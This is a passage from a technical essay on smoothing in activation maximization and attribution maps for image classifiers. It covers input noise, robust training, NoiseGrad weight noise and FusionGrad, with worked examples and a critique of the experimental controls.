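### The noise level and the number of copies

Kaur and colleagues repeated the search at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. At 0.25, the search tended to scatter features of the class across the image, and at 1.0 it tended to produce a single object. They don't explain the effect, but arithmetic suggests a reason. Suppose a pattern brightens a patch by 0.1 and the noise level is 1.0. Averaged over a patch of 100 values, the noise is still about 0.1, as large as the pattern. Over 10,000 values it falls to 0.01, a tenth of the pattern's size. A network can therefore rely only on large structures under strong noise, so the search has to produce them to get a reliably high score.

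They also varied the number of noisy copies per step from 1 to 75. They saw no large difference beyond 20 copies. With a single copy, the images were slightly less developed (a terrier had fewer ears) but still recognizable.

Since each step uses new noise, the errors of the single copies largely cancel over 300 steps. As a rough example, suppose the random part of one sampled gradient is four times as long as the useful part, the useful direction stays the same, and every step has length 0.7. Each single-copy step then moves the image 0.17 in the useful direction and 0.68 in a random one. After 300 steps, ignoring the distance limit, the useful movements add up to about 51 and the random ones to about 12. Twenty copies would raise the useful part of each step to 0.52, so the image would develop three times as fast. The slower progress with one copy is consistent with a slightly underdeveloped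 terrier.

### Two changes at once

However, the experiment has a serious gap because it changed the training and the objective together. Kaur and colleagues compared an ordinary network under the raw objective with a noise-trained network under the smoothed objective. Even their σ = 0 images come from an ordinarily trained network.

| Network's training | Raw objective | Smoothed objective |
|---|---|---|
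| Ordinary | Grainy images | Not tested |
| On noisy images | Not tested | Recognizable images |

The comparison between noise levels may have the same problem. Randomized smoothing usually trains the network with the same level of noise used in the average. If that was done here, the network changed along with σ.

The two changes can have very different effects. For example, if two neighbouring pixels are equal in every training photograph, a linear score that gives them weights of 5 and −3 has the same value as one that gives them weights of 1 and 1, since both pairs add up to 2. Ordinary training therefore does not favour either pair. But if training adds independent noise of variance σ² to each pixel, the noise gives the score a variance of 34σ² with the first pair and 2σ² with the second, so training on noisy images pushes the weights towards 1 and 1. This example is adapted from one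 that *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) uses to explain adversarial training.

The gradient of a linear score is its weights, so training with noise replaces a jagged gradient with an even one. Smoothing the objective after ordinary training leaves the average gradient here at 5 and −3. Noise during training can thus remove a kind of jaggedness that noise during the search does not.

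Smilkov and colleagues tested all four combinations of noise during training and noise when computing the output, but for attribution maps. On a small digit classifier and on Inception v3, noise at either stage made the maps cleaner, and noise at both looked best. This is the most direct evidence that the two contributions are separate, but it doesn't show how much each matters in a search, where small errors in the gradient can build up over hundreds of steps.

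Later studies examined noisy training on its own. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) trained a series of small ResNet18 networks with increasing amounts of Gaussian noise and examined their plain gradients, apparently without averaging over noisy copies. Up to a point, more training noise made the gradients look more like natural image structure. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that noisy training reduced the speckle in attribution maps, but that they still looked much worse than maps from adversarially trained networks.

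Kaur and colleagues, by contrast, saw little difference when they replaced their noise-trained base network with one that was also adversarially trained. They smoothed the objective in both cases, which may have made up for the weaker training. The studies used different networks and noise levels, so comparing them gives only weak evidence for this explanation.

Smoothing may add little when the network is already robust. *SAM* (2020) reports that robust classifiers already have smooth gradients, which change much less than those of ordinary classifiers when noise is added to the image. If the noise-trained ResNet-50 behaves the same way, a raw search on it would also produce recognizable images, and their quality would be due mostly to the training.

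### Input noise on ordinary networks

The other untested combination, a smoothed search on an ordinary network, matters more for activation maximization because people usually want to study a network they already have. It is also relevant to the later claim by Bykov and colleagues that only weight noise suits activation maximization.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from the MACO experiment of Fel and colleagues on FlexiViT. Adding pixel noise to a search without random crops made the images statistically somewhat closer to photographs. A second measure, the distance between an image's internal representation and those of real photographs of the class, fell by 4%, from 707.3 without noise to 680.1 with it. But the noise was weak, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and MACO already fixes how much fine detail the image contains, which prevents most of the static that noise might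 have removed.

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, used stronger noise on ordinary pretrained vision transformers. The noise level started at 0.5 and fell steadily to zero over 400 steps, much like the classical schedule, which starts with an easy, heavily smoothed problem. They reported that the noise helped and obtained readable images from many kinds of transformer. However, every search also used random shifts, random colour changes and a total variation penalty, and they did not report a comparison with only the noise removed.

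Input noise does not guarantee a readable image, even alongside three other remedies. Ghiasi and colleagues used the same combination to visualize the transformers' keys, queries and values, the internal vectors that control how information passes between parts of the image, but fine-grained patterns still dominated the pictures. They suspect that these vectors encode too many concepts in too few numbers.

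Menn and colleagues computed adversarial changes to 200 photographs using 270 downloaded classifiers and 10 noisy copies of each photograph per classifier, then averaged the 2,700 changes for each photograph. A single network's change looks like static, but in the averages for one attack method, people could identify the photographed object 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing among the 20 classes. Without the noise, the objects were fainter but still visible, although there were only a tenth as many changes to average. The noise was therefore not essential, and it may have helped only by supplying more samples. Menn and colleagues averaged separately computed changes instead of maximizing an averaged objective.

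Averaging over other disturbances has not closed the gap between ordinary and robust networks either. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) compares images from an ordinary VGG16, made with random shifts and rotations, with images from a robust network. The shifts and rotations improved the VGG16 images, but these were still far less clear than the robust network's. All this suggests that input smoothing helps ordinary networks somewhat and robust training helps much more. One could test this directly, with little compute, by running the 2019 search on an ordinary ResNet-50 with smoothing and on the noise-trained one without it.

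### Why robust networks might have readable gradients

Srinivas and colleagues offer an explanation that covers both adversarial and noisy training. Real photographs are a tiny part of all possible pixel arrays, and the researchers treat them as lying on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Some small changes to a photograph, such as turning a dog's head slightly, stay on the surface, but most, including nearly all static, leave it. A network is off-manifold robust if changes that leave the surface affect its output much less than changes along it.

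In the two-pixel example, the manifold is the line on which both pixels are equal. The weights (5, −3) are the sum of an even part (1, 1), which points along the line, and a jagged part (4, −4), which points away from it. The jagged part accounts for 32/34, or 94%, of the squared length of the gradient, and for the same share of the variance that pixel noise causes in the score. Srinivas and colleagues prove that these two shares are equal for any differentiable network when the noise is very small. An off-manifold robust network must therefore have gradients that point along the manifold, towards other plausible images.

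The equality follows almost directly from the definition of a gradient, but it doesn't explain why robust training should favour one kind of direction when its penalties on sensitivity apply equally to all of them. Srinivas and colleagues propose that the preference comes from the need for accuracy. A classifier has to respond to changes along the manifold, which distinguish a cat from a dog, but it can ignore changes that leave the manifold without losing accuracy on real photographs. In the example, going from (5, −3) to (1, 1) loses no accuracy, while going on to (0, 0) would make the score useless. They support this with an argument about linear models and don't claim a proof for deep networks.

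They also refine what the gradient should point towards. If the background of a photograph doesn't affect the label, an ideal classifier ignores it, even though changing the background gives another natural image. Its gradient therefore covers only the parts of the image that distinguish the classes.

To test the idea, they trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, which contains 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, using several robust training methods at many strengths. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, to estimate the 128 directions, out of 3,072, that lie along the manifold at each photograph. As the training became stronger, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell first, while sensitivity along the manifold stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

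They then compared each network's gradients with the output of a diffusion model that estimates which pixel changes make an image more probable. The resemblance rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and declined in the excessively robust networks. That peak is the best evidence for the theory, because the resemblance would have kept rising if more robustness always gave better gradients. The evidence is still a correlation between two approximations, since the autoencoder only estimates the manifold and the diffusion model stands in for an unavailable ideal classifier.

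Other work is mostly compatible with this account. *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) had already proposed that two terms are enough, one that makes the network smooth and one that orients the boundary between classes. These resemble the penalty and the accuracy requirement in the later theory. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) builds a method on the off-manifold account, which suggests acceptance but doesn't independently test the account.

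*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that, across 10,000 photographs, the gradients of robust networks were strongest along edges, while those of ordinary networks tended, less markedly, to be stronger away from edges. Training networks to align their gradients with edges also made them more robust. A robust network's attribution maps may therefore look natural partly because they follow edges already in the photograph.

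Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) provide the most serious qualification in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They ran plain gradient ascent on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, starting from random static and stopping once the target class's probability exceeded 90%. One network classified 43% of test images correctly under adversarial attack, yet the images generated from it were unrecognizable for all ten classes. Of four networks shown side by side, the one with 60% accuracy under attack produced a recognizable dog and horse, and the one with 71% produced a recognizable dog, horse and deer.

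For these classes, the images accepted by the network varied in the fewest independent directions. The effective number of directions was 80 for the deer, compared with about 3,060 out of 3,072 for an ordinary network and about 10 for real photographs of a class. So robustness improves the images only when it is strong enough to rule out most of the static that a network would otherwise accept.

The result doesn't contradict Kaur and colleagues, whose search started from a photograph or a class-like blur, averaged over noise, and ran for 300 steps regardless of the network's confidence. But it shows a limit of the off-manifold theory, which describes gradients at real photographs. A search from static starts far from the manifold, where the theorem doesn't determine the gradient's direction.

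## Noise on the weights: how NoiseGrad smooths the objective

Whereas Kaur and colleagues added noise to the image, NoiseGrad makes many copies of the network with slightly altered weights and averages the clean image's score over them. Bykov and colleagues posted the method in 2021 and published it at the AI conference AAAI in 2022. Most of their work concerns attribution maps, where NoiseGrad is a counterpart to SmoothGrad, but the same average can also be the objective in activation maximization.

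### The algorithm

NoiseGrad multiplies every weight of the trained network by its own random factor, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.2, a weight of 0.5 typically ends up between 0.4 and 0.6, and a weight of 0.01 between 0.008 and 0.012. A weight of zero stays at zero. A weight changes sign only if its factor is negative, which at this σ means more than five standard deviations below the mean. In ResNet-18, a classifier with about 11.7 million weights, this happens to about three weights each time the factors are drawn.

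Doing this M times gives M altered networks, with weights W₁ to W_M. The search then looks for

x* = argmax (1/M) Σ g(x, Wᵢ).

At each step, the program computes the gradient for the same image on every altered network, averages the gradients and updates the image. The search can keep its existing constraints, such as a penalty, a Fourier basis or random shifts. In climate science, *Finding the right XAI method* (2023) also included the unaltered network when averaging attribution maps. With 25 altered copies, the original counts for 1/26 of the result.

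NoiseGrad's formula maximizes the average class output across the noisy networks. BIFOLD's *shining a light into the black box of ai systems*, an article from the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, describes the result as an image that maximizes the output for all of them at once, which is helpful but not quite accurate. With three noisy networks, an image that scores 10 on each averages 10, while one that scores 40, 0 and 0 averages 13.3, so the second image ranks higher. Averaging works against flukes only if no single network can produce a score large enough to outweigh the others.

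The program can draw the M networks once and keep them, or draw new ones at every step. Fixed networks are convenient, and the torch-dreams visualization library has an option for passing in several models together, described in its PyPI documentation, *Making neural networks more interpretable, for research and art*. But a search on fixed networks can exploit peculiarities that those M networks share, so its score tends to be higher than the true smoothed score. Scoring the finished image on a fresh set of altered networks would measure the difference.

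### Moving the decision boundary

Bykov and colleagues give two reasons for adding noise to the weights. One is that NoiseGrad moves the decision boundary, the set of inputs on which a classifier's two leading classes tie, while keeping the input fixed. They expected this to help in a similar way to SmoothGrad, which moves the input instead.

For a single weighted sum, noise on the weights can have the same effect as noise on the input. For example, suppose a classifier has two inputs with weights 1 and −1, and chooses class A if the weighted sum is positive and class B if it is negative. Its boundary is the line where the two inputs are equal. The input (0.9, 1) has a sum of −0.1, so it belongs to B. If NoiseGrad changes the weights to 1.2 and −0.9, the boundary rotates, the sum becomes 1.08 − 0.9 = 0.18, and the same input belongs to A. Keeping the original weights and changing the input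 to (1.08, 0.9) gives the same sum.

This equivalence breaks down in a whole network. Each channel has its own weights, so a draw of weight noise disturbs each channel differently, and in general no single change to the image could have the same effect on all of them. Convolutions also reuse one kernel at every position, so a random factor that strengthens a kernel weight strengthens it across the whole image. Pixel noise varies from one position to the next, so it largely cancels when a later layer sums over a wide area, but noise on a shared kernel doesn't cancel that way.

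The boundary argument also fits attribution maps better than activation maximization. The image behind an attribution map may lie close to a boundary, but a search for a very high logit usually moves so far from the boundary that its exact position matters little. The more relevant effect for a search is that the altered networks have somewhat different gradients at the same image, so directions that appear in only a few of these gradients tend to cancel when averaged.

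### The altered networks as a stand-in for a Bayesian posterior

The other reason comes from Bayesian statistics. Ordinary training produces one set of weights. A Bayesian treatment instead assigns a probability to every possible set of weights, based on a prior p(W), which describes what is plausible before seeing any data, and a likelihood p(D | W), which measures how well the weights account for the training data D. The posterior is proportional to their product. A tempered posterior raises this product to a power:

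p_T(W | D) ∝ [p(D | W) p(W)]^(1/T).

At a temperature of T = 1, this is the ordinary posterior. Suppose one set of weights is 100 times as probable as another at T = 1. At T = 2 it is only 10 times as probable, and at T = 0.5 it is 10,000 times as probable. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) calls posteriors with T above 1 warm and those with T below 1 cold. (Some researchers use "tempering" for a version that applies the power only to the likelihood, as *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) points out.)

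NoiseGrad needs a warm posterior, because its networks have to differ enough to move the boundary. Some research on prediction recommends the opposite. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), from which Bykov and colleagues took the idea of a tempered posterior, found that cold posteriors predict significantly better than the ordinary one. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* disputes this and attributes most of the effect to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. Because of this dispute, the Bayesian argument alone can't justify a particular noise level. The dispute also doesn't settle which temperature is best for explanations, since an average can predict well without giving a clear picture, or vice versa.

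A bigger problem is that NoiseGrad sets its noise from the size of each weight alone, without using the training data. A posterior is narrow in directions that the data constrain and wide in the others. In the earlier example of two neighbouring pixels that are equal in every training photograph, the data determine only the sum of the two weights. If the trained weights are 5 and −3, the posterior allows large changes to both as long as the sum stays near 2. NoiseGrad at σ = 0.2 adds independent noise to them with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.6, so their sum has a standard deviation of about 1.2.

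NoiseGrad's average weights also differ from the posterior's. They stay at 5 and −3, while the posterior's are 1 and 1 under a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, so averaging over the posterior would remove the jagged part of the gradient.

Multiplicative noise does have a Bayesian meaning in one form of dropout, a method that disturbs a network during training to prevent overfitting. In *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015) showed that this form amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in which each weight has a normal distribution with a standard deviation proportional to its size. NoiseGrad uses the same distribution, but it adds a fixed amount of noise after training has ended, whereas their method adjusts the weights while the noise is present and can also learn how much noise to apply.

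### The comparison with Laplace approximations

Bykov and colleagues call NoiseGrad a crude version of a Laplace approximation, a standard way to estimate the posterior over a network's weights. The Laplace approximation centers a normal distribution on the trained weights and sets its width from the curvature of the training loss, with higher curvature giving a narrower distribution. For a single weight with curvature h, the standard deviation at temperature T is √(T/h), so at T = 1, curvatures of 100 and 1 give standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. If both weights equal 0.5, NoiseGrad at σ = 0.2 gives each a standard deviation of 0.1, regardless of their curvatures.

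The researchers compared NoiseGrad with two such approximations. The diagonal version treats every weight separately, like NoiseGrad, while the KFAC version also captures some correlations between weights in the same layer. As a toy problem, they fitted a curve to 250 points using a network with two layers of 10 units. They set the noise levels so that all methods had about the same error on 150 test points, and used 1,000 networks from a much more careful sampling method as a reference. NoiseGrad's uncertainty estimate was similar to the other methods', though not quite as precise.

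The researchers repeated the comparison with attribution maps for a ResNet-18 trained on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of object. NoiseGrad used σ = 0.1, and they adjusted the two Laplace approximations until the altered networks performed about equally well on test data. The maps looked only slightly different, and all three methods located the objects about equally well.

The similarity between the maps supports NoiseGrad as a substitute that takes less compute, since it needs neither the curvature nor the training data to draw its samples. It is weaker evidence that the samples resemble the posterior, because the maps might look alike only because many kinds of moderate weight noise clean them up equally well. A Laplace approximation centred on the trained weights also has some of the same limits as NoiseGrad. In the two-pixel example, it would also keep the average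 at 5 and −3.

### What weight noise does to one ReLU unit

We can work out NoiseGrad's effect on a single ReLU unit exactly. The unit passes a weighted sum of its inputs, m = Σ wᵢxᵢ, through the ReLU. (A bias counts as one more weight whose input is always 1.)

After NoiseGrad changes each weight to wᵢ(1 + σzᵢ), where the zᵢ are independent standard normal numbers, the weighted sum becomes

m + σ Σ wᵢxᵢzᵢ.

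A sum of independent normal numbers is also normal, so the new weighted sum has a normal distribution with mean m and variance

s² = σ² Σ wᵢ²xᵢ².

Kingma and colleagues give the same result for their version of dropout. To find the average output, write the noisy sum as m + sz. It is positive when z is above −m/s, and the ReLU replaces everything below that with zero, so the average is the integral of (m + sz)φ(z) from −m/s upwards. Here φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below a. The part of the integral with m gives m Φ(m/s), and the part with sz gives s φ(m/s). The average output is therefore

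h = m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s).

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) uses the same integral. According to *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024), Frey and Hinton first used it for neural networks in 1999.

For the weights (1, −1), σ = 0.2 and the input (1, 0.9), the weighted sum is m = 0.1, and s² = 0.04 × (1 + 0.81) = 0.0724, so s = 0.269. Then m/s = 0.372, Φ(0.372) = 0.645 and φ(0.372) = 0.372. The average output is 0.1 × 0.645 + 0.269 × 0.372 = 0.165. For the input (0.9, 1), m is −0.1 and s is the same, so the average output is −0.1 × 0.355 + 0.269 × 0.372 = 0.065.

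| Input | Raw output | Average output | Raw gradient | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.165 | (1, −1) | (0.70, −0.60) |
| (0.9, 1) | 0 | 0.065 | (0, 0) | (0.40, −0.30) |

The lower row matters most for a search. The original unit is inactive at (0.9, 1), so its gradient is zero and doesn't show that a small change to the input would activate it. About 35.5% of the altered units are active there and have nonzero gradients. With a step size of 0.2, one step along the average gradient moves the input to about (0.98, 0.94), where the original unit is also active.

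The average gradient isn't simply a smaller copy of (1, −1). Differentiating h gives

∂h/∂xᵢ = Φ(m/s) wᵢ + φ(m/s) σ² wᵢ² xᵢ / s.

The first term is the unit's usual gradient, scaled by the share of altered units that are active. The second term comes from the noise. Larger inputs make the weighted sum vary more, and since the ReLU sets only negative values to zero, more variation raises the average output. This term pushes an input away from zero, whatever the sign of its weight.

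A unit with the weights (1, −1) detects a difference between two neighbouring pixels, so it outputs zero when they are equal, however bright they are. With weight noise, its average output is 0.113 for (1, 1) and still zero for (0, 0), so the smoothed unit responds slightly more to bright equal pixels than to dark ones, unlike the trained unit. Input noise also raises the average output, but by the same amount for both inputs, so it does not have this effect.

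Multiplicative weight noise also keeps its effect as the contrast of the image grows. If all the inputs become ten times as large, so do m and s, and Φ(m/s) doesn't change. At (9, 10), the silent unit still passes 35.5% of its usual gradient, plus the extra term. With input noise of 0.2 per pixel, s stays at 0.283 however large the inputs are, so the unit passes 36% of its usual gradient at (0.9, 1), 24% at (1.8, 2) and only 0.02% at (9, 10). A search that keeps raising the contrast can therefore make a fixed level of pixel noise ineffective.

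### From one unit to a deep network

A linear unit has no cutoff, so the random part of its weighted sum averages to zero in the output. Its average output is m and its average gradient is w, the same as without noise. Input noise also leaves both averages unchanged. If a strided layer puts a checkerboard pattern into a linear network's gradient, averaging over NoiseGrad's altered weights does not remove it.

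The same reasoning applies to the last layer of most classifiers, which computes each logit as a weighted sum with no ReLU after it. The noise on its weights is independent of the noise in earlier layers, so it leaves the average logit unchanged and only makes the samples vary more. A program could add no noise to that layer and still maximize the same smoothed objective.

Layers after the first are harder to analyze because the formula for h assumes fixed inputs, and their inputs are random. Each noisy weight multiplies a noisy activation, so the sum is no longer exactly normal. Units in a later layer also share inputs, so their errors are correlated.

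Noise on a network's input raises similar difficulties. *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (2019) uses an exact formula for networks with one hidden layer and a linear approximation for deeper ones. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (2026) derives the mean and covariances after a ReLU whose inputs are normally distributed, for use in networks with many layers. The ReLU's outputs aren't normally distributed, though, because many of them are exactly zero, so exact formulas for a layer don't give the exact average for a deep network.

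Small effects can also build up or cancel. In the example, noise raises the average output by 0.065 for both inputs. If a later unit subtracts one output from the other, the increases cancel and the difference stays at 0.1. If it adds them, the total rises from 0.1 to 0.23. A deep network contains many combinations of both kinds, and we can't determine from the one-unit result which will dominate for a given logit.

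Depth also makes the size of the disturbance hard to predict. Along a single chain of 18 weights, the product of the 18 random factors at σ = 0.2 has a standard deviation of about 1.0, as large as its mean. But a wide layer adds up many such chains, and much of their noise cancels, so a σ that is mild for one architecture can be destructive for another.

The analysis shows that weight noise can smooth a network's kinks and restore gradients through silent units. Experiments are needed to determine whether this makes a deep network's images more readable.

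### Choosing the noise level by its effect on accuracy

Because a suitable σ depends on the network, Bykov and colleagues set it indirectly. They increase the noise until the altered networks lose about 5% of the original's accuracy, measured relative to chance. The relative accuracy drop is

AD(σ) = 1 − (acc(σ) − chance) / (acc(0) − chance),

where acc(σ) is the accuracy with noise level σ and chance is the accuracy of random guessing. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, chance is 0.1%. If its accuracy is 70%, the target is 0.1 + 0.95 × (70 − 0.1), or about 66.5%.

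Subtracting chance accuracy makes little difference here, but it matters when there are few classes. A two-class network with 90% accuracy is 40 points above chance. A 5% drop takes away 2 of those points, so the target accuracy is 88%. Without the correction, it would be 85.5%.

The 5% figure comes from an experiment with attribution maps. The researchers pasted handwritten digits onto small photographs, trained several types of network to recognize the digits, and measured how well the maps highlighted the area around the digit. On 200 test images per network, map quality generally rose with the noise until accuracy had dropped by about 5%, then fell.

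That gives the rule some support for attribution maps but very little for activation maximization. The best noise level for explaining a photograph may not be the best for a search that starts from static and runs for hundreds of steps. Accuracy also measures how well the altered networks classify real photographs, while most of the images in the search may look nothing like them.

Overall accuracy can hide large differences between classes, too. If the noise destroyed a network's ability to recognize 50 of its 1,000 classes and left the others alone, total accuracy would fall by roughly 5%. A search for one of those 50 classes would then maximize the average score of networks that no longer recognize it. Measuring accuracy separately on the class to be visualized could reveal this problem. For a neuron inside the network, the equivalent check is whether the altered networks still respond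 most strongly to the same photographs.

### FusionGrad: noise on both the weights and the input

Bykov and colleagues also combine the two kinds of noise in a method that they first called NoiseGrad++ and later FusionGrad. It adds random numbers to the pixels, multiplies the weights by random factors, and averages over both. As an objective for a search, this would be

E[g(x + τz, W′)],

where τ is the noise level for the pixels and W′ stands for the altered weights. They defined FusionGrad for attribution maps, but a search can use it as well, with the pixel noise added only to copies of its current image.

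Using both kinds of noise at full strength would disturb the network more than either alone. For one weighted sum, the variance with both is

Σ wᵢ² (σ²xᵢ² + τ² + σ²τ²).

The last term is small at usual noise levels, so the two variances nearly add. To allow for this, the original recipe sets the pixel noise to 10% of the image's pixel range, the bottom of the range recommended for SmoothGrad, and then raises the weight noise until the joint accuracy drop reaches 5%. In a later ImageNet experiment, the researchers halved both levels, from 0.2 to 0.1 for the weights and from about 0.48 to 0.24 for the pixels. If the two noises have equal full-strength variance, halving both levels makes their combined variance about half of what either one alone had before.

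### How many samples, and what they cost

As with input noise, the sampling error falls as 1/√M, where M is the number of altered networks. With 25 networks, the error is a fifth of the standard deviation of a single draw, and with 100 it is a tenth. For attribution maps, Bykov and colleagues found that 25 to 50 samples were enough and that more made no visible difference. For FusionGrad, they used 10 draws each of weight noise and input noise.

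A handful of draws may not be enough for a precise gradient at one step, as the silent ReLU unit shows. Its average output is 0.065, but single draws have a standard deviation of 0.123, and nearly two thirds of them give zero. With 25 draws, the standard error of the average is still 0.025, and reducing it to a tenth of the average would take about 360 draws. A search that uses fresh draws at each step doesn't need that precision every time.

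Each NoiseGrad sample requires more computation than a SmoothGrad sample. Both methods compute one gradient per sample, but SmoothGrad draws a random number for each pixel value and NoiseGrad draws one for each weight, which is about 78 times as many for ResNet-18 on a 224 by 224 pixel image. With 100 samples on a GPU, Bykov and colleagues measured NoiseGrad as about 7.5 times slower than SmoothGrad for plain gradient maps, but only about twice as slow for Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that computes many gradients per map. On a CPU, the two methods took about the same time because most of it was spent computing gradients.

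The choice between fixed and fresh networks affects how much computation and memory an activation maximization run needs. A run of 2,560 steps with 50 fixed copies of ResNet-18 needs 585 million random numbers at the start and 128,000 gradient computations, compared with 2,560 gradient computations for a raw search. Drawing one fresh network per step keeps the number of gradients at 2,560 but takes about 30 billion random numbers. Storing 50 copies of ResNet-18 takes about 2.3 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, and storing 50 copies of the larger ViT-B/16 takes about 17 gigabytes.

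Input noise is also more practical because a program can send many noisy images through one network at once, which graphics processors do very efficiently. But each NoiseGrad sample needs its own weights, and Kingma and colleagues note that optimized convolution software can't handle a separate set of filters for each example.

Their own shortcut is to draw the noisy weighted sums directly from the normal distribution with mean m and variance s². For a fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes 1,000 random numbers per example instead of a million and gives the same distribution of outputs. The shortcut isn't exact for convolutional layers, because all positions share the same altered kernel, while independent draws at each position would act as if every position had its own.

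## What the NoiseGrad experiments show about readable images

Bykov and colleagues tested weight noise in activation maximization on an ImageNet ResNet-18. They maximized the logits of several classes, once on the trained network and once on the average of its noisy copies, and compared the resulting images. They describe the NoiseGrad images as more vivid and easier for people to understand. For two classes, pug and Persian cat, they also compared the methods after different numbers of steps and saw an improvement even after few steps. BIFOLD also shows the pug and the cat and reaches the same conclusion.

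The NoiseGrad researchers judged the images only by comparing them side by side. They didn't ask anyone to name the classes or rate the images, and they report no score for them. They also knew which row came from their own method, unlike the raters in the EnergyDPS study.

Even a blind test of recognizability would be incomplete, because the input that most strongly activates a class logit may not be a typical member of the class. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) found that the "Siberian husky" logit of an ImageNet ResNet-18 was extremely high for photographs of several dogs together, which belong to the class "dogsled", and that snowy backgrounds seemed to raise it too. An accurate visualization of this logit might therefore show a team of dogs in snow, although viewers would probably find a portrait of one husky easier to recognize.

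### The settings behind the pictures

The paper doesn't give the noise level σ or the number of altered networks M for these pictures. If the researchers followed their own rule, they chose σ so that accuracy fell by about 5%, but their other experiments allow a wide range of values. They used 0.1 for the comparison with Laplace approximations, and their attribution maps of digits looked best between 0.2 and 0.4. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.4 multiplies by 16 the variance that the noise adds to a unit's weighted sum. For M, they recommend 10 samples in the main text and 25 to 50 in the appendix.

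It is also unclear whether the baseline was free of smoothing. The researchers made the images with the library documented in *torch dreams* (Deb, 2021). By default, it randomly rotates, scales and shifts the image during the search, with scale factors from 0.5 to 1.1, a much wider range than the 5% in the GoogLeNet study. If the researchers kept these defaults, their baseline already used a smoothed objective, and the experiment shows the effect of adding weight noise to random transformations, not the effect of weight noise alone.

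### The scores for attribution maps

The measured results come from the digits pasted onto photographs, the task that Bykov and colleagues also used to check the 5% rule. They chose the photographs at random, so the background gave no clue to the digit. For a small classifier, ResNet-9, they computed plain gradient maps for 256 test images and scored them in four ways:

| Method | Localization (higher is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Robustness (lower is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) |
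|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.73 | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.63 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.347 | 0.059 | 0.53 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.58 |
| FusionGrad | 0.84 | 0.370 | 0.015 | 0.57 |

Localization is the fraction of the 256 highest-ranked pixels that lie in a 256-pixel box around the digit. The image has 1,024 pixels, so a random map would score about 0.25, or 64 pixels. The baseline puts about 187 in the box, SmoothGrad 212, NoiseGrad 214 and FusionGrad 216. Nearly all the improvement therefore comes from adding noise, and very little from moving it from the input to the weights.

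To test faithfulness, the researchers repeatedly blacked out 32 pixels and measured how well the map's values for those pixels predicted the change in the class score. FusionGrad improves on the baseline by about 0.03, which is small compared with the spread of about 0.15 in the faithfulness scores. Weight noise has its clearest advantage in robustness, measured as the largest change in the map when the image changes slightly. NoiseGrad's figure is less than half of SmoothGrad's. The baseline does best on sparseness, which measures how strongly a map concentrates on a few pixels, because averaging tends to spread relevance over more pixels.

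NoiseGrad's lead over SmoothGrad also depends on the noise levels. When the researchers tuned both methods on 200 test images, SmoothGrad (input noise) and NoiseGrad (weight noise) could rank the pixels about equally well, although the results varied less with weight noise. So some of the differences under the standard settings may reflect how well the rule for setting the noise level works for each method.

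None of the four scores carries over to activation maximization:

- **Localization** needs an image with an object in a known place. A search makes its own image, and can put the object anywhere or draw it several times.
- **Faithfulness** checks a map's predictions about individual pixels. A visualization contains colours, not predictions of how much each pixel matters.
- **Robustness** compares the maps of two similar images. A search has no given image to change. One could compare runs from different starting points, but a method that always produced the same misleading picture would do very well on that test.
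- **Sparseness** rewards concentration on a few pixels. A good visualization of a unit that detects fur or grass might fill the whole frame.

Besides, gradient errors that are barely visible in an attribution map can build up over a search until they dominate the finished picture. Bykov and colleagues also report better attribution maps on ImageNet with a ResNet-18, the architecture they used for their activation maximization pictures, but the same objections apply.

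### Input noise can smooth the search too

Bykov and colleagues write that NoiseGrad, "unlike SmoothGrad", can enhance activation maximization, and they present this as an advantage of weight noise. The contrast holds if SmoothGrad is defined narrowly, as averaging attribution maps over noisy copies of a given photograph.

Kaur and colleagues had already used input noise to smooth a search in 2019, but their network had trained on noisy images, so their results don't show how much input noise helps on an ordinary ResNet-18. It is still an open question whether weight noise works better than input noise. The NoiseGrad pictures don't allow that comparison because none of them came from a search with input noise.

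The two kinds of noise depend differently on contrast and on shared kernels, but either could give clearer pictures.

### Comparisons that would separate the causes

The most basic missing control is a baseline that uses as much computation as NoiseGrad. If M were 10, the baseline could run for ten times as many steps as the NoiseGrad search, or run ten times from different starting images and keep the result with the highest logit. The pictures of the pug and the cat at different step counts help a little, because a viewer can compare an early NoiseGrad image with a late baseline image. But M is unknown, so the viewer can't tell which two images took the same amount of computation.

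A second control would use the extra gradients for random transformations. At each step, the program could shift, rotate and scale the image in ten different ways and average the ten gradients, with the weights unchanged. It could also make the transformations stronger. If the results were equally good, vivid images would not require weight noise. The ten gradients could also come from copies of the image with pixel noise, which would allow a direct comparison with SmoothGrad's kind of averaging.

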